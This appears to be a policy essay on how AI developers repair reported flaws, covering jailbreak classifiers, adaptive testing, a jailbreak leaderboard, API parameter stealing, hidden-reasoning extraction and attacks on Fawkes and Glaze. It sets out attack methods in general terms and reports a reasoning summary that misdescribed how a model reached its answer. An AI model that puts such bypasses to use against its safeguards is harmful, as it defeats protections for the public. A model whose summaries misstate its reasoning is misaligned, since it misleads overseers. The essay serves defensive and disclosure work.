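A safety classifier can catch a wider range of jailbreaks than a text filter because it learns what a group of jailbreaks have in common. To train one, the developer needs several working examples from the finder and an explanation of the method, so that staff can produce more examples. A few failed attempts also help indicate which parts of the attack matter. The work can take weeks or less, as it did when Anthropic trained a classifier on the Amazon technique.

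In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues tested how well a defence can be adapted using only a few examples of an attack. They had a language model write many variations on a handful of successful jailbreaks of one kind, then used these to adapt the defence. Their best method, which trained a classifier on the variations, blocked new jailbreaks of the same kind very well, but did less well when the researchers altered the attack. The method suits a developer who has just received a report, because it turns one finder's examples into a much larger training set. But it depends on somebody reporting the attack, and it offers little protection against attacks that work in an entirely different way.

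These experiments are relevant to Google's claim that repairing jailbreaks takes long-term work, and to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply that a few examples can be enough. The two sides partly mean different repairs. A few examples can be enough for a developer that already has a good classifier and people to retrain it, but building that system takes much longer. Timm and colleagues, including Gleave, say that the most robust safeguards they tested appear to result from more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

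Google is probably right about the underlying weakness and about the time a company needs to build strong defences. But a company building a classifier needs examples of what it should catch, and it can get them from a finder's report with little effort.

### The cost of wrong refusals

A classifier that covers more attacks will usually also block more harmless requests. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests but also refuses 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. It then misses one harmful request and refuses about 5,000 harmless ones. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost ten thousand to one, so even with these low error rates, only about one refusal in fifty is correct.

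The table compares this classifier with three alternatives. All the numbers are invented.

| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests missed | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 0.5% | 1 | About 5,000 |
| Stricter | 99.9% | 2% | 0.1 on average | About 20,000 |
| More lenient | 90% | 0.05% | 10 | About 500 |
| Original plus a second check | 98% | 0.05% | 2 | About 500 |

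The stricter classifier prevents one more harmful answer, on average, but makes 15,000 more wrong refusals. That may be worth it if the answer could help someone make a biological weapon, but hardly if it is a phishing email. The last row adds a more careful classifier that examines only the requests the original one flags, and is assumed to release 90 per cent of the harmless ones and 1 per cent of the harmful ones. This cuts wrong refusals by nine tenths and lets through one more harmful request. Two-stage designs like the one on Claude Fable 5 are attractive for this reason, and they also save money because the expensive check runs on only a small share of the traffic.

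Wrong refusals affect some users more than others. If security staff send 20,000 of the million requests and receive all 5,000 wrong refusals, the model wrongly refuses a quarter of their requests and none from other customers. An average over all users would not show this, so a developer should measure wrong refusals separately for the people whose legitimate work most resembles the attack.

Some developers may decide that a repair isn't worth this cost. The security company LayerX told Anthropic about a way to get Claude to attack computer networks, and the loophole was still open weeks later, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in 2026. Closing it might have stopped some attackers, but it could also have stopped companies from testing their own defences. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, predicted that a growing number of attacks would force AI companies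 to reconsider. The article doesn't establish that Anthropic left the loophole open on purpose. A finder in LayerX's position would benefit from being told whether the developer had chosen not to close it.

### Retraining the model

Retraining changes how the model itself responds, so it can protect users even where no classifier is in use. The developer needs many examples of the attack in varied wording, and the answers the model should have given. The developer must then check that the model has not become worse at other tasks. One report rarely provides enough examples, and the change may have to wait for the next version of the model.

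Developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training works only partly. The Indian Express reports that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by rewriting harmful requests in a different literary style. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, said their style was just one example among many. The models had apparently learned to refuse requests that sounded dangerous, but they did not reliably refuse the same requests in unfamiliar language.

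A developer can go further with adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it the correct response to each attack that succeeds. Zou and colleagues considered this the most effective known way to make machine-learning models robust. But they doubted that a language model trained this way would keep all its abilities, because older kinds of model had lost some of theirs. They also asked whether the model would resist an attacker who searched for longer.

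### Redesigning the system

A developer can also accept that the model will sometimes comply and use other parts of the system to catch it when it does. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. One filter screens what the user sends, including text in code or inside images, and takes the earlier conversation into account. Another screens the model's answer. It can catch dangerous instructions however the attacker phrased the request, but it may miss them if the model writes the answer in code.

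Two further monitors look for signs of a problem before the answer reaches the user. One reads the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, where the signs may be clear even when they aren't in the answer. The other is a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Timm and colleagues say such a classifier is often harder to bypass than a text filter because it uses the model's own processing of its output. Developers still have to calibrate it and check that it works.

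The Indian Express quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying of layered safeguards that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." Extra layers help less when the same attacks get past all of them. If an attack has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of three layers, and the chances are independent, it passes all three once in a thousand attempts on average. If any disguise that gets past one layer also gets past the other two, the attack still succeeds one time in ten. A finder can help by reporting which layer seemed to respond, for example whether the model refused in its own words or a separate system cut the answer off.

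Building layered defences is the slowest repair, but some companies have done it. Anthropic deployed a system called Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI put layered defences on its ChatGPT Agent that July. Constitutional Classifiers follow a written list of principles about what content to allow, according to Anthropic (2025), and focus on a narrow set of harms. Once such a system exists, the developer can respond to a new report by quickly changing one layer, while the others limit the damage if that change is too narrow.

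### Why a repair needs an adaptive attack

Rerunning the reported attack is a necessary test of a repair, but a text filter can pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI's first filter blocked the published request but not a close variant. A better test is an adaptive attack, in which the tester redesigns the attack using knowledge of how the defence works.

Average success rates can make a weak repair look strong. Suppose that an attacker can disguise a request in 1,000 ways, and that a new classifier reliably blocks 990 of them. A tester who picks disguises at random will report that the repair stops 99 per cent of attacks. But an attacker will keep trying until one works, which takes about a hundred attempts, and will then use that disguise every time, so the repair only delays them. The delay still matters, because a developer that watches for repeated failures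 might ban the account before the attacker succeeds, but the 99 per cent figure is a poor measure of how safe the system is.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) applied the stricter test to other researchers' published defences. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using both automated search and human testers, and got past most of them. Many of these defences had looked almost unbreakable in their inventors' own tests, which had mainly used fixed collections of old attacks. A fixed collection can be a reasonable choice because it takes few resources, anyone can repeat the test, and the results are easy to compare. But it doesn't measure protection against attackers who adapt to the defence, as real ones do.

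The attackers in the experiment had more time and skill than most people who misuse a chatbot, so a repair that fails against them may still stop many casual users. Developers should therefore report how much effort the attack took, as well as whether it succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute's measurements, in which the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from minutes to hours, are more informative than a claim that a safeguard is secure.

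The person who reported the attack is a good choice to test the repair, since they understand why the attack worked. The developer can explain the repair to them and let them try to defeat it before release. The developer should also bring in someone new, because the original reporter may keep returning to the same idea.

Anthropic has arranged something similar on a larger scale. In May 2025, Anthropic says, it invited outside researchers to attack an updated version of its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before deploying it publicly, and offered up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak. The reward gave attackers a reason to try hard while the company could still change the defence. The trial ended on 18 May, and four days later the company moved the participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4. These trials would be more convincing to outsiders if Anthropic also published how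 many people took part, how long they spent and what they found.

After repairing a flaw, a developer should keep every reported attack that exploited it and try those attacks, with new variations, on each new model. Timm and colleagues recommend turning such attacks into reusable templates for this purpose. Without these tests, a change to the model or one of its filters can reopen an old flaw without anyone noticing.

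### How unevenly developers have closed known techniques

Timm and colleagues, most of whom work with Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, provide the best recent comparison of how well developers have dealt with publicly available jailbreaks. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, largely from papers, code repositories and online forums, and tested 1,500 combinations of them on leading models in late June and mid-July 2026. An experienced tester chose 500 of the combinations, and the other 1,000 were random.

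The tests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. To save money, the team first tried each combination on a few harmful requests and continued only with those that worked at least half the time. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it then succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in one of the areas.

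| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Scoring errors cannot explain a gap this large. AI models judged the answers, and when people checked 600 of them, they found that the AI judges had wrongly counted only 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes. The judges had missed about 24 per cent of the real successes, so the true totals for Grok and Gemini are probably higher. However, the judges did not check whether the answers were technically correct, so the table does not show how many of these jailbreaks would have helped someone build a weapon. The costs are also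 for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, and are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay.

The results weaken the argument that developers can do little about jailbreaks until research advances. Two companies had blocked public techniques that worked hundreds of times on their competitors' models, and Timm and colleagues say the necessary defences are publicly described. Google and SpaceXAI could adopt these defences without waiting for a finder to report each combination. Doing so may still take many months, given how long the two leading companies took.

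A developer can make its model more resistant to jailbreaks in one area without making it more resistant in others. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3, but none were on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Outsiders can't tell whether SpaceXAI retrained the model or added a filter for biology, but whatever it changed didn't stop the general techniques from working in the other areas.

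The zeros for Claude and GPT should be interpreted more cautiously. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share of all combinations that work could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so the random search could have missed roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make that less likely but can't rule it out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak, found elsewhere, that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

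The leaderboard also excluded adaptive attacks. Every combination, including any follow-up messages, was fixed in advance and not changed in response to the model's answers. A model that scored zero therefore resisted a broad sample of known techniques, which is a reasonable minimum to expect of a repair, but it might not resist a determined attacker.

Repeating the test is less informative if developers know its contents. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted copy before publication so that they could improve their safeguards. This was responsible, but a company could now block the listed combinations and score well next time without defending against the underlying techniques. FAR.AI plans to revise its methods regularly, and it will need combinations that developers have not seen. Until the weaker models improve, an attacker whom Claude or GPT refuses can try the same techniques on Grok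 or Gemini, so a repair at one company protects the public less than one would expect from its own test results.

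## Removing a feature from later versions

A developer can respond to an attack by removing the function it depends on, usually when a new version comes out. This affects every customer who used the function, including those who never misused it. Filters, classifiers and retraining instead leave a product's functions in place and try to block their misuse.

Removal makes most sense when the function itself causes the flaw. If an API returns information that reveals a secret, an attacker and an honest customer may send identical requests, and a filter can't tell them apart. Even where the requests differ, attackers can disguise them or spread them across many accounts. Removal stops these attacks too, because the server no longer offers the function. Monitoring also costs money for as long as the function exists, because the developer has to store requests, search them for suspicious patterns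 and investigate the results. If few customers need the function, removing it may be cheaper. But removal is harder on those customers than a classifier's occasional wrong refusal, because their software fails every time it calls the function.

### Stealing one layer of a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Until March 2024, OpenAI's API could show customers the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Another setting, the logit bias, let them raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens, for example to make a model answer a multiple-choice question with one of the allowed letters.

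In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) combined settings that each looked harmless and worked out scores that the API was not meant to reveal. From those scores they recovered the model's final layer, the grid of numbers that turns the model's internal state into scores. The layer's width is a clue to the size of the whole model, which companies often keep secret.

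Carlini and colleagues copied the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12 in fees. Measuring the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost them about $200 and $800. They estimated that copying the final layers of those models would cost ten times as much, but they didn't try because they wanted to keep the parameters secure. They saw no immediate practical use for a stolen layer and no obvious way to copy a second one. The finding mattered mainly because nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a commercial language model.

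The researchers describe the disclosure in a blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a demonstration in November, and in December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also told several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variation of the attack worked on them. After what they call a standard 90-day period, Google changed its API, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the team then published.

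OpenAI gave the team permission before it extracted anything from the company's models, and confirmed that the results were correct. It asked the team not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers agreed and deleted the data they had collected. They had better access than most people who find attacks, because most of the team worked at Google DeepMind and one member worked at OpenAI. An outsider such as Rivasseau, who struggled even to get a reply, could hardly have expected a developer to check his measurements.

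Keeping the width secret achieved little, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had found the same weakness independently. Their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, came out in the same month and gave an estimate of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Carlini and colleagues cited the independent discovery as evidence that malicious actors could find the flaw too, which is a fair argument for having set a deadline.

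### Choosing how much to remove

Carlini and colleagues considered several defences. The table compares the main changes a developer could make to the API.

| Change | Effect on the attack | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bias setting | Stops it | They lose every use of the setting |
| Replace the setting with a list of banned tokens | Stops it | They can forbid tokens but not adjust their scores |
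| Forbid using bias and probabilities together | Makes it about ten times as expensive | They lose only the uses that need both |
| Add random noise to the scores | Stops it if there is enough noise | The model may become less useful |
| Limit biased requests for each prompt | Can hide the width of larger models | The developer has to track everyone's requests, which threatens privacy |
| Look for suspicious patterns | Uncertain, because attackers can often evade such detectors | Honest customers may trigger false alarms |

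Google and OpenAI both limited the use of logit bias with reported token probabilities. OpenAI had made a similar repair in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining probabilities with a setting that repeated their prompt. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer wrote that after the March change, the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the probabilities that the API reported. The customer had used the combination to get probabilities for a chosen set of tokens, and asked other users for a workaround.

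The attack remained possible, but at ten times the old price, copying the final layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost roughly $20,000 to $80,000, depending on the version. A rival company could afford that but would gain very little. The team's most efficient method that didn't use probabilities also needed about fifteen times as many requests for each score, which would give the developer more chances to notice the attack. The repair was therefore reasonable for a flaw that exposed one layer, though a tenfold price increase would have been far too weak a defence if the attack had copied whole models.

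Anthropic's models were not vulnerable, because the company had never offered a bias setting. A developer that never offers a risky function does not have to remove it later, but its customers also miss out on the function's legitimate uses.

The change also took a tool away from researchers. Finlayson and colleagues had shown that outsiders could use the same information to identify which model had produced an output and to detect certain kinds of updates. These checks help anyone who wants to know whether a company has changed a model since its last safety test. Once OpenAI reported the probabilities without the bias, the cheap method of collecting a complete set stopped working.

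### Prefilled answers in Claude 4.6

Anthropic used to let customers write the opening words of Claude's answer, and Claude would continue from there, a practice known as prefilling. *Prefill Claude's response*, an Anthropic guide still online in October 2025, called this a "powerful technique" and recommended it for skipping introductions, enforcing a data format and keeping Claude in character during role-play. Prefilling did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering.

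In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which returned an error when a request included a prefilled answer. Sonnet 4.6 did the same. In its migration guide's entry on the change, Anthropic listed alternatives such as structured outputs, which make the model's answer follow a set format. It gave no reason there for the removal and mentioned no attack, so the entry is not evidence that Anthropic removed the feature for security.

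Removing prefilling from Claude 4.6 meant that customers had to rewrite working software. ProAndMax, in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, complained that there had been "No deprecation period, just gone", and that replacing prefilled answers throughout a large program was not a quick fix. ProAndMax wrote a small library that intercepts the prefilled words and turns them into an instruction to begin the answer with them. This avoids rewriting the program, but the model may not follow the instruction exactly, whereas prefilled words were certain to appear.

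Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a company that makes tools for building AI agents, reports that the removal also caused silent failures and malformed requests. Agno released its fix on 2 April, about two months after Opus 4.6 came out. A notice period would have let toolmakers find such problems before their customers did. Anthropic would have had a good reason to skip the notice period if it had been closing a serious security hole, but customers could not tell from the removal notice whether it was.

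### Edits around stored reasoning

Later in 2026 Anthropic restricted another function, and this time explained why. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide most of their models' reasoning from customers. Their APIs send the encrypted reasoning to the customer's software, which returns it with the rest of the conversation at the next turn. The model can then use its earlier reasoning without the company having to store it.

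Many programs edit a conversation before sending it back to the API. They shorten old messages to save space, update the model's instructions or change the list of tools it can use. On newer Claude models, the API checks whether anything before a piece of stored reasoning has changed. If so, it returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to let the API discard the reasoning and continue without it.

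According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic says that users could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the earlier conversation, and that companies use this to copy its models through distillation, training one model on another's output. It argues that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Anthropic's technical documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, adds that the check stops people from reusing reasoning under new and possibly hostile instructions.

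Anthropic was concerned about copying before it introduced the restriction. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accuses the AI company MiniMax of redirecting nearly half its copying traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. It also describes resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. This would explain why Anthropic first restricted new accounts, where it reports the most abuse, but the evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

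*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that hidden reasoning was exposed. The researchers developed an attack that recovered hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including reasoning that belonged to other people. They decoded 315,320 pieces of stored reasoning that people had posted publicly, often without realising what was inside, and found 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Some private details appeared only in the hidden reasoning, so a user who cleaned up the visible conversation before sharing it would have missed them.

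Another researcher, Green, had reported the underlying weakness in May 2026. Panfilov and colleagues relay Green's account that the companies did not acknowledge "any security implications arising from side channels or replay attacks". Before publishing in August, Panfilov and colleagues sent the companies full technical details and preliminary findings from their scans of public data. All the model companies acknowledged this report, and the attack then stopped working. The companies may already have been preparing a fix, but their different responses to the two reports suggest that a finder whose report gets little interest should demonstrate what the flaw does to real users.

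The researchers recommended tying stored reasoning to the user and conversation that produced it, and preventing one model from reading another's. Anthropic has since done much of this. On four of its newest models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. This protects customers directly, because a stranger who finds a shared transcript can no longer use those models to read what is hidden in it. The check on edits does more to protect Anthropic from competitors, and it benefits the public only if copied models are more dangerous.

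Panfilov and colleagues warned that such ties would interfere with shortening conversations and switching between models. Anthropic has supplied replacements for many of the affected functions, including a summariser that runs on its own servers, but several are still in beta. Customers can discard the reasoning, but they may then pay for significantly more output, and Anthropic advises discarding it only while they update their software. Customers who use Anthropic's summariser instead of their own may also find it harder to switch suppliers.

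The repairs also removed a way to check whether the companies describe their models' reasoning accurately. Customers usually see a summary of the reasoning, and Panfilov and colleagues found a considerable number of misleading summaries. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 stated the answer to a mathematics problem before trying to solve it, but the summary described a methodical calculation. The researchers suggest that companies might eventually stop encrypting older models' reasoning so that more people can examine it. That would preserve some outside oversight while exposing less of what competitors most want to copy, though the companies would still have to keep users' private information out of shared transcripts.

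### Older versions and the end of SSL 3.0

Removing a feature from new versions leaves it in the old ones. In July 2026, five months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 still accepted prefilled answers. The check on edits around stored reasoning doesn't cover Claude Opus 5 or earlier Opus models. This overlap gives customers time to adapt, but attackers can use the older versions too.

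Browser makers faced the same problem with SSL 3.0, a 1996 protocol for encrypting web connections. Its successor, TLS, came out in 1999, but browsers kept supporting SSL 3.0 so that they could connect to old servers. In October 2014 three Google researchers, Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz, published an attack called POODLE. Someone who controlled a victim's network connection could use it to read small pieces of encrypted traffic, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in to a website.

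The flaw was in the design of SSL 3.0, so no patch to a single browser or server could make the protocol safe. Up-to-date browsers were also vulnerable, because an attacker could make them fall back from TLS to SSL 3.0. Few people still needed SSL 3.0, which Mozilla found accounted for about 0.3 per cent of Firefox's encrypted connections. Mozilla disabled it by default that December, and Google disabled it in Chrome soon afterwards. In June 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, prohibited its use.

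This was close to an ideal case for removal, since the flaw was in the feature itself, almost nobody depended on it and a better replacement had existed for fifteen years. Still, the remaining 0.3 per cent amounted to millions of connections a day, and people with very old software lost access to some websites. Removal didn't completely end the problem either. In December 2014 researchers found a similar mistake in some products' implementations of TLS, and those products needed separate patches.

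POODLE also showed that an old version can endanger people who use the new one. Panfilov and colleagues similarly warn that a flaw in an AI company's weakest or oldest model can let attackers bypass the safeguards on its best. A developer that removes a function from its newest model should therefore check whether an attacker could get the same information or abilities through an older one. AI companies that run their models on their own servers, such as Anthropic, can choose when to withdraw an old model, while browser makers had to wait for millions of server owners to upgrade.

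### Telling a security removal from a commercial one

Companies have commercial reasons to remove features, such as saving money or hindering competitors, and "security" is a convenient explanation for customers who complain. A removal can also serve both commercial and security purposes. When OpenAI limited the bias setting, it closed a flaw that researchers had reported, but it was protecting its own secrets more than its customers.

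Timing is the easiest evidence to check. The 2024 changes came about three months after private reports and shortly before publication, which strongly suggests that the reports prompted them. Timing is weaker evidence when a company releases new models every few weeks, because almost any removal will follow some report. Rivasseau faced this problem when Claude Fable 5 came out without a setting his attack had relied on. Anthropic's restrictions on stored reasoning followed the reports by Green and by Panfilov and colleagues, but the company had begun restricting access earlier. When Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in July, other Claude models already could not read Fable 5's reasoning.

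A stated reason is more useful if it is specific enough for outsiders to test. Anthropic says that certain edits could expose hidden reasoning, so a researcher can check whether the new restriction prevents that. Many removals come with no explanation. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says, without giving reasons, that customers can no longer turn off the model's reasoning or force it to use a tool. The reason could be security, cost or the way Anthropic trained the model, and customers have no good way to tell which.

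Whether a company makes exceptions for researchers is another clue to its motive for removing a feature. A company that mainly fears attackers can let vetted researchers keep using the feature under supervision, much as OpenAI allowed Carlini and colleagues to test its models, but one that wants to hide its methods has reason to refuse researchers too. Anthropic's help page mentions no exemption for researchers. It does exempt older accounts on four models, which spares existing customers some work but helps only those researchers who have an old account. The lack of a research exemption fits a commercial motive but doesn't prove one, since giving anyone extra access to hidden reasoning risks a leak.

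Crediting the people who reported a flaw takes a company almost no effort and lets outsiders compare their report with the change. Google published POODLE under its researchers' names, so anyone could see which flaw the browser makers were responding to. Anthropic names no outside reporter in its explanation of preserved thinking, even though Panfilov and colleagues had recommended similar restrictions. Anthropic may have designed its restrictions independently, or the reporters may not have asked for credit. But if Anthropic had said whether their report contributed, customers could have judged more easily how much of the disruption was meant to protect them.

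## When an update cannot protect what is already released

An AI company can withdraw an old model from its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded or a protected picture that a stranger has saved. If someone defeats the protection on either, the developer can improve the next release, but every earlier copy stays vulnerable. Researchers have argued about this mostly with regard to tools that alter pictures to stop AI models from learning from them.

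### Waiting for a better model

In July 2020 researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a free program meant to protect people from face recognition. Companies train face recognition systems partly on photos they collect from the web. Fawkes makes small, hard-to-see changes to a photo that lead a model trained on it to learn the wrong features. The model should then fail to recognise the same person in an unaltered photo, such as one from a security camera. By April 2021 people had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times.

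Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that tools that alter photos to block facial recognition cannot protect anyone for long, because the user has to choose an alteration before posting the photo, while the company that collects it can keep it and choose a training method later.

They describe this as a game played in rounds. In each round, users post new photos with the best protection they have, and the company adds the photos to its collection. Suppose that in round ten the company gets a method that resists every protection used in rounds one to nine. It can then train on the old photos and ignore the new ones, since a model trained on photos of someone at twenty can still recognise them at thirty. The protection on each photo therefore has to work against every future method.

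The researchers tested this on photos of 530 celebrities. An ordinary model misidentified people protected by Fawkes or a similar tool called LowKey 55 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for unprotected people. But anyone could use the tools, so a company could use them to prepare its model, after which protected people were no harder to recognise than anyone else. A company could also wait for a newer model. Fawkes failed against a face recognition model that came out in March 2021, eight months after the tool, even though nobody had designed the model to defeat it.

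In April 2021 the Fawkes team released a major update that worked every time against the model they had designed it for. But when half of a person's photos had the old protection and half had the new, the same model misidentified that person only 6 per cent of the time. The update did very little for people who had relied on the first version. Even one unprotected photo weakened the protection considerably, and many people had put photos online before Fawkes existed.

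These tests probably made recognition easier than it is in practice, because the photos were tidy and only one person at a time was using protection. The researchers had also adapted the model that defeated LowKey themselves, and they knew of no face recognition system built on it. The argument about timing doesn't depend on these details, but it assumes the attacker is willing to wait. Eight months of protection is useful against a person who wants a match today, but less useful against a police force or a stalker who can use the match years later.

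### What Glaze offered artists

The Chicago group later applied a similar idea to art. Someone who trains an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures can produce new ones in the same style, which may draw customers away from the artist. The group's tool, Glaze, alters pictures before the artist posts them so that the generator learns a different style. *Glaze* (2023), the paper by Shawn Shan and colleagues that introduced the tool, says that professional artists were losing their livelihoods to such imitations and that art students were giving up. In the team's survey, 92 per cent of artists considered the alterations small, and artists judged that Glaze disrupted imitation.

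Others soon claimed to have defeated Glaze. Spawning, an organisation that lets artists opt out of AI training, reported an apparent bypass in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* and said it was sharing the findings with the developers. In December 2023 the Glaze team responded to a published attack called IMPRESS. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the attackers' code and reported several limitations, including that IMPRESS had little effect for artists who weren't already well represented in the generator's training data, who most need protection.

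Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, designed their study to meet such objections. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist they trained a generator on 18 protected pictures, using four methods of getting around the protection that someone with little skill could carry out. They then showed people pairs of generated pictures, one from protected art and one from unprotected art, and asked which was better or closer to the artist's style. People would choose the picture from protected art half the time if protection made no difference, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

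With Glaze, people chose the imitation made from protected art about 30 per cent of the time even when the researchers did not try to get around the protection. The researchers had only used a different standard training program from the one in the Glaze team's tests. With the most effective method, the figure for the typical artist rose to about 40 per cent. This method worked about as well for contemporary artists (43.5 per cent) as for historical ones (42.2 per cent), so the objection to IMPRESS does not apply to it. When the researchers took the best result from all four methods, the imitations were as good as those from unprotected art for most artists. This comparison favours the attack, since they imitated the unprotected art only once, but a real forger could also try several methods.

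The judges were paid online workers because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people's opinion matters commercially because they are the potential customers. The results also varied a good deal between artists, and an artist cannot check how well the protection works for their own style.

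### What the next version changed

Hönig and colleagues told the developers of all three tools before publishing. Glaze 2.0 came out after their study of version 1.1 ended, so they tried their methods on it too, and the methods still worked. The Glaze team thanked them for the disclosure, built its own copy of the most effective attack and confirmed that it greatly weakened version 1 and had some effect on 2.0. The team then released version 2.1 with what it called short-term tweaks and promised a stronger update later.

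The researchers acknowledge that version 2.1 protects against the specific attacks in their paper. The Glaze team became more cautious after the researchers shared their code, which produced better imitations than the team's own version of the attack had. The team said that version 2.1 was still stronger than earlier versions, but that the attack's effect varied by artist and tended to be greater on smooth, clearly coloured styles such as anime and cartoons. If the team had received the code from the start, it could have tested the update against the actual attack before releasing it.

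Version 2.1 of Glaze can't change pictures that artists have already posted. The researchers needed only 18 pictures to imitate a style, so an artist who has posted twenty with version 1 remains exposed, even if the new version protects later pictures well. The Glaze team expects artists to protect their old pictures again and replace the posted copies. That helps against forgers who find only the new copies, but a forger may already have the old ones or find them in an internet archive.

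### The argument over publishing

Nicholas Carlini worked on the attacks on both Fawkes and Glaze. Ben Zhao, the professor whose group makes Glaze, posted messages about him to a public chat server with 15,000 members. Carlini received copies and took them as an accusation that he did not care about the people his work affected. In his essay *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) replied that how long to wait before publishing depends on whether anyone can patch the flaw. When he found holes in websites, he told the owners and let them fix the problem. A break in a widely used cipher would be different, because anyone who had saved copies of encrypted files could now read them, and delay would only lead more people to encrypt files with the broken cipher.

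He puts Glaze in the same category as the cipher. His group sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors, but did not wait for a patch. He argues that with every day of silence, more artists would post pictures they wrongly thought were safe. He concludes that it is always better to publish an attack on Glaze sooner.

That goes too far, because early publication can also do harm. It tells forgers how to use the pictures that are already online, and the artists can do nothing about those. Carlini kept quiet for four years about a flaw in his university's enrolment system, partly because students couldn't stop using it and a warning would not have helped them. Artists can stop posting, so a warning does help them with future work. The harm was also probably small in this case, since the attack used ordinary tools that existed before Glaze did. With a more original attack, whoever finds it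 could announce at once that the protection fails and hold back the method while the developers prepare an update.

The Glaze team objects more to the paper's message than to its timing. It takes the researchers to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, and replies that antivirus programs and spam filters are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. Artists suffer harm every day, and the Glaze website adds that laws could take years and arrive too late. The comparison with antivirus software is weak, because an antivirus update protects the whole computer from then on, while a Glaze update protects only new copies of pictures. But the team is right that a tool can do good before someone breaks it.

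Hönig and colleagues worry about artists who would have been more careful without the tool. Whether they or the Glaze team are right depends largely on how many such artists there are. Suppose that 1,000 artists use a tool, of whom 900 would have posted their work anyway and 100 post only because they trust the protection, and that forgers copy 20 per cent of artists who post without protection. If the tool halves that risk, it saves 90 of the 900 from being copied, but 10 of the other 100 are copied who would have been safe had they not posted. If it reduces the risk only to 19 per cent, it saves 9 of the 900, and 19 of the other 100 are copied.

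In general, a tool reduces the number of artists copied if it cuts the risk by a larger fraction than the fraction of its users who would otherwise have kept their work offline (a tenth in this example). Neither side gives a figure for how many users would have kept their work offline, but publicity about the tool's weaknesses should lower that fraction, because cautious artists will stop relying on the tool. Publishing the attack therefore makes it easier to justify offering Glaze to everyone else, and the two sides' positions are more compatible than their dispute suggests.

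### LightShed and general-purpose models

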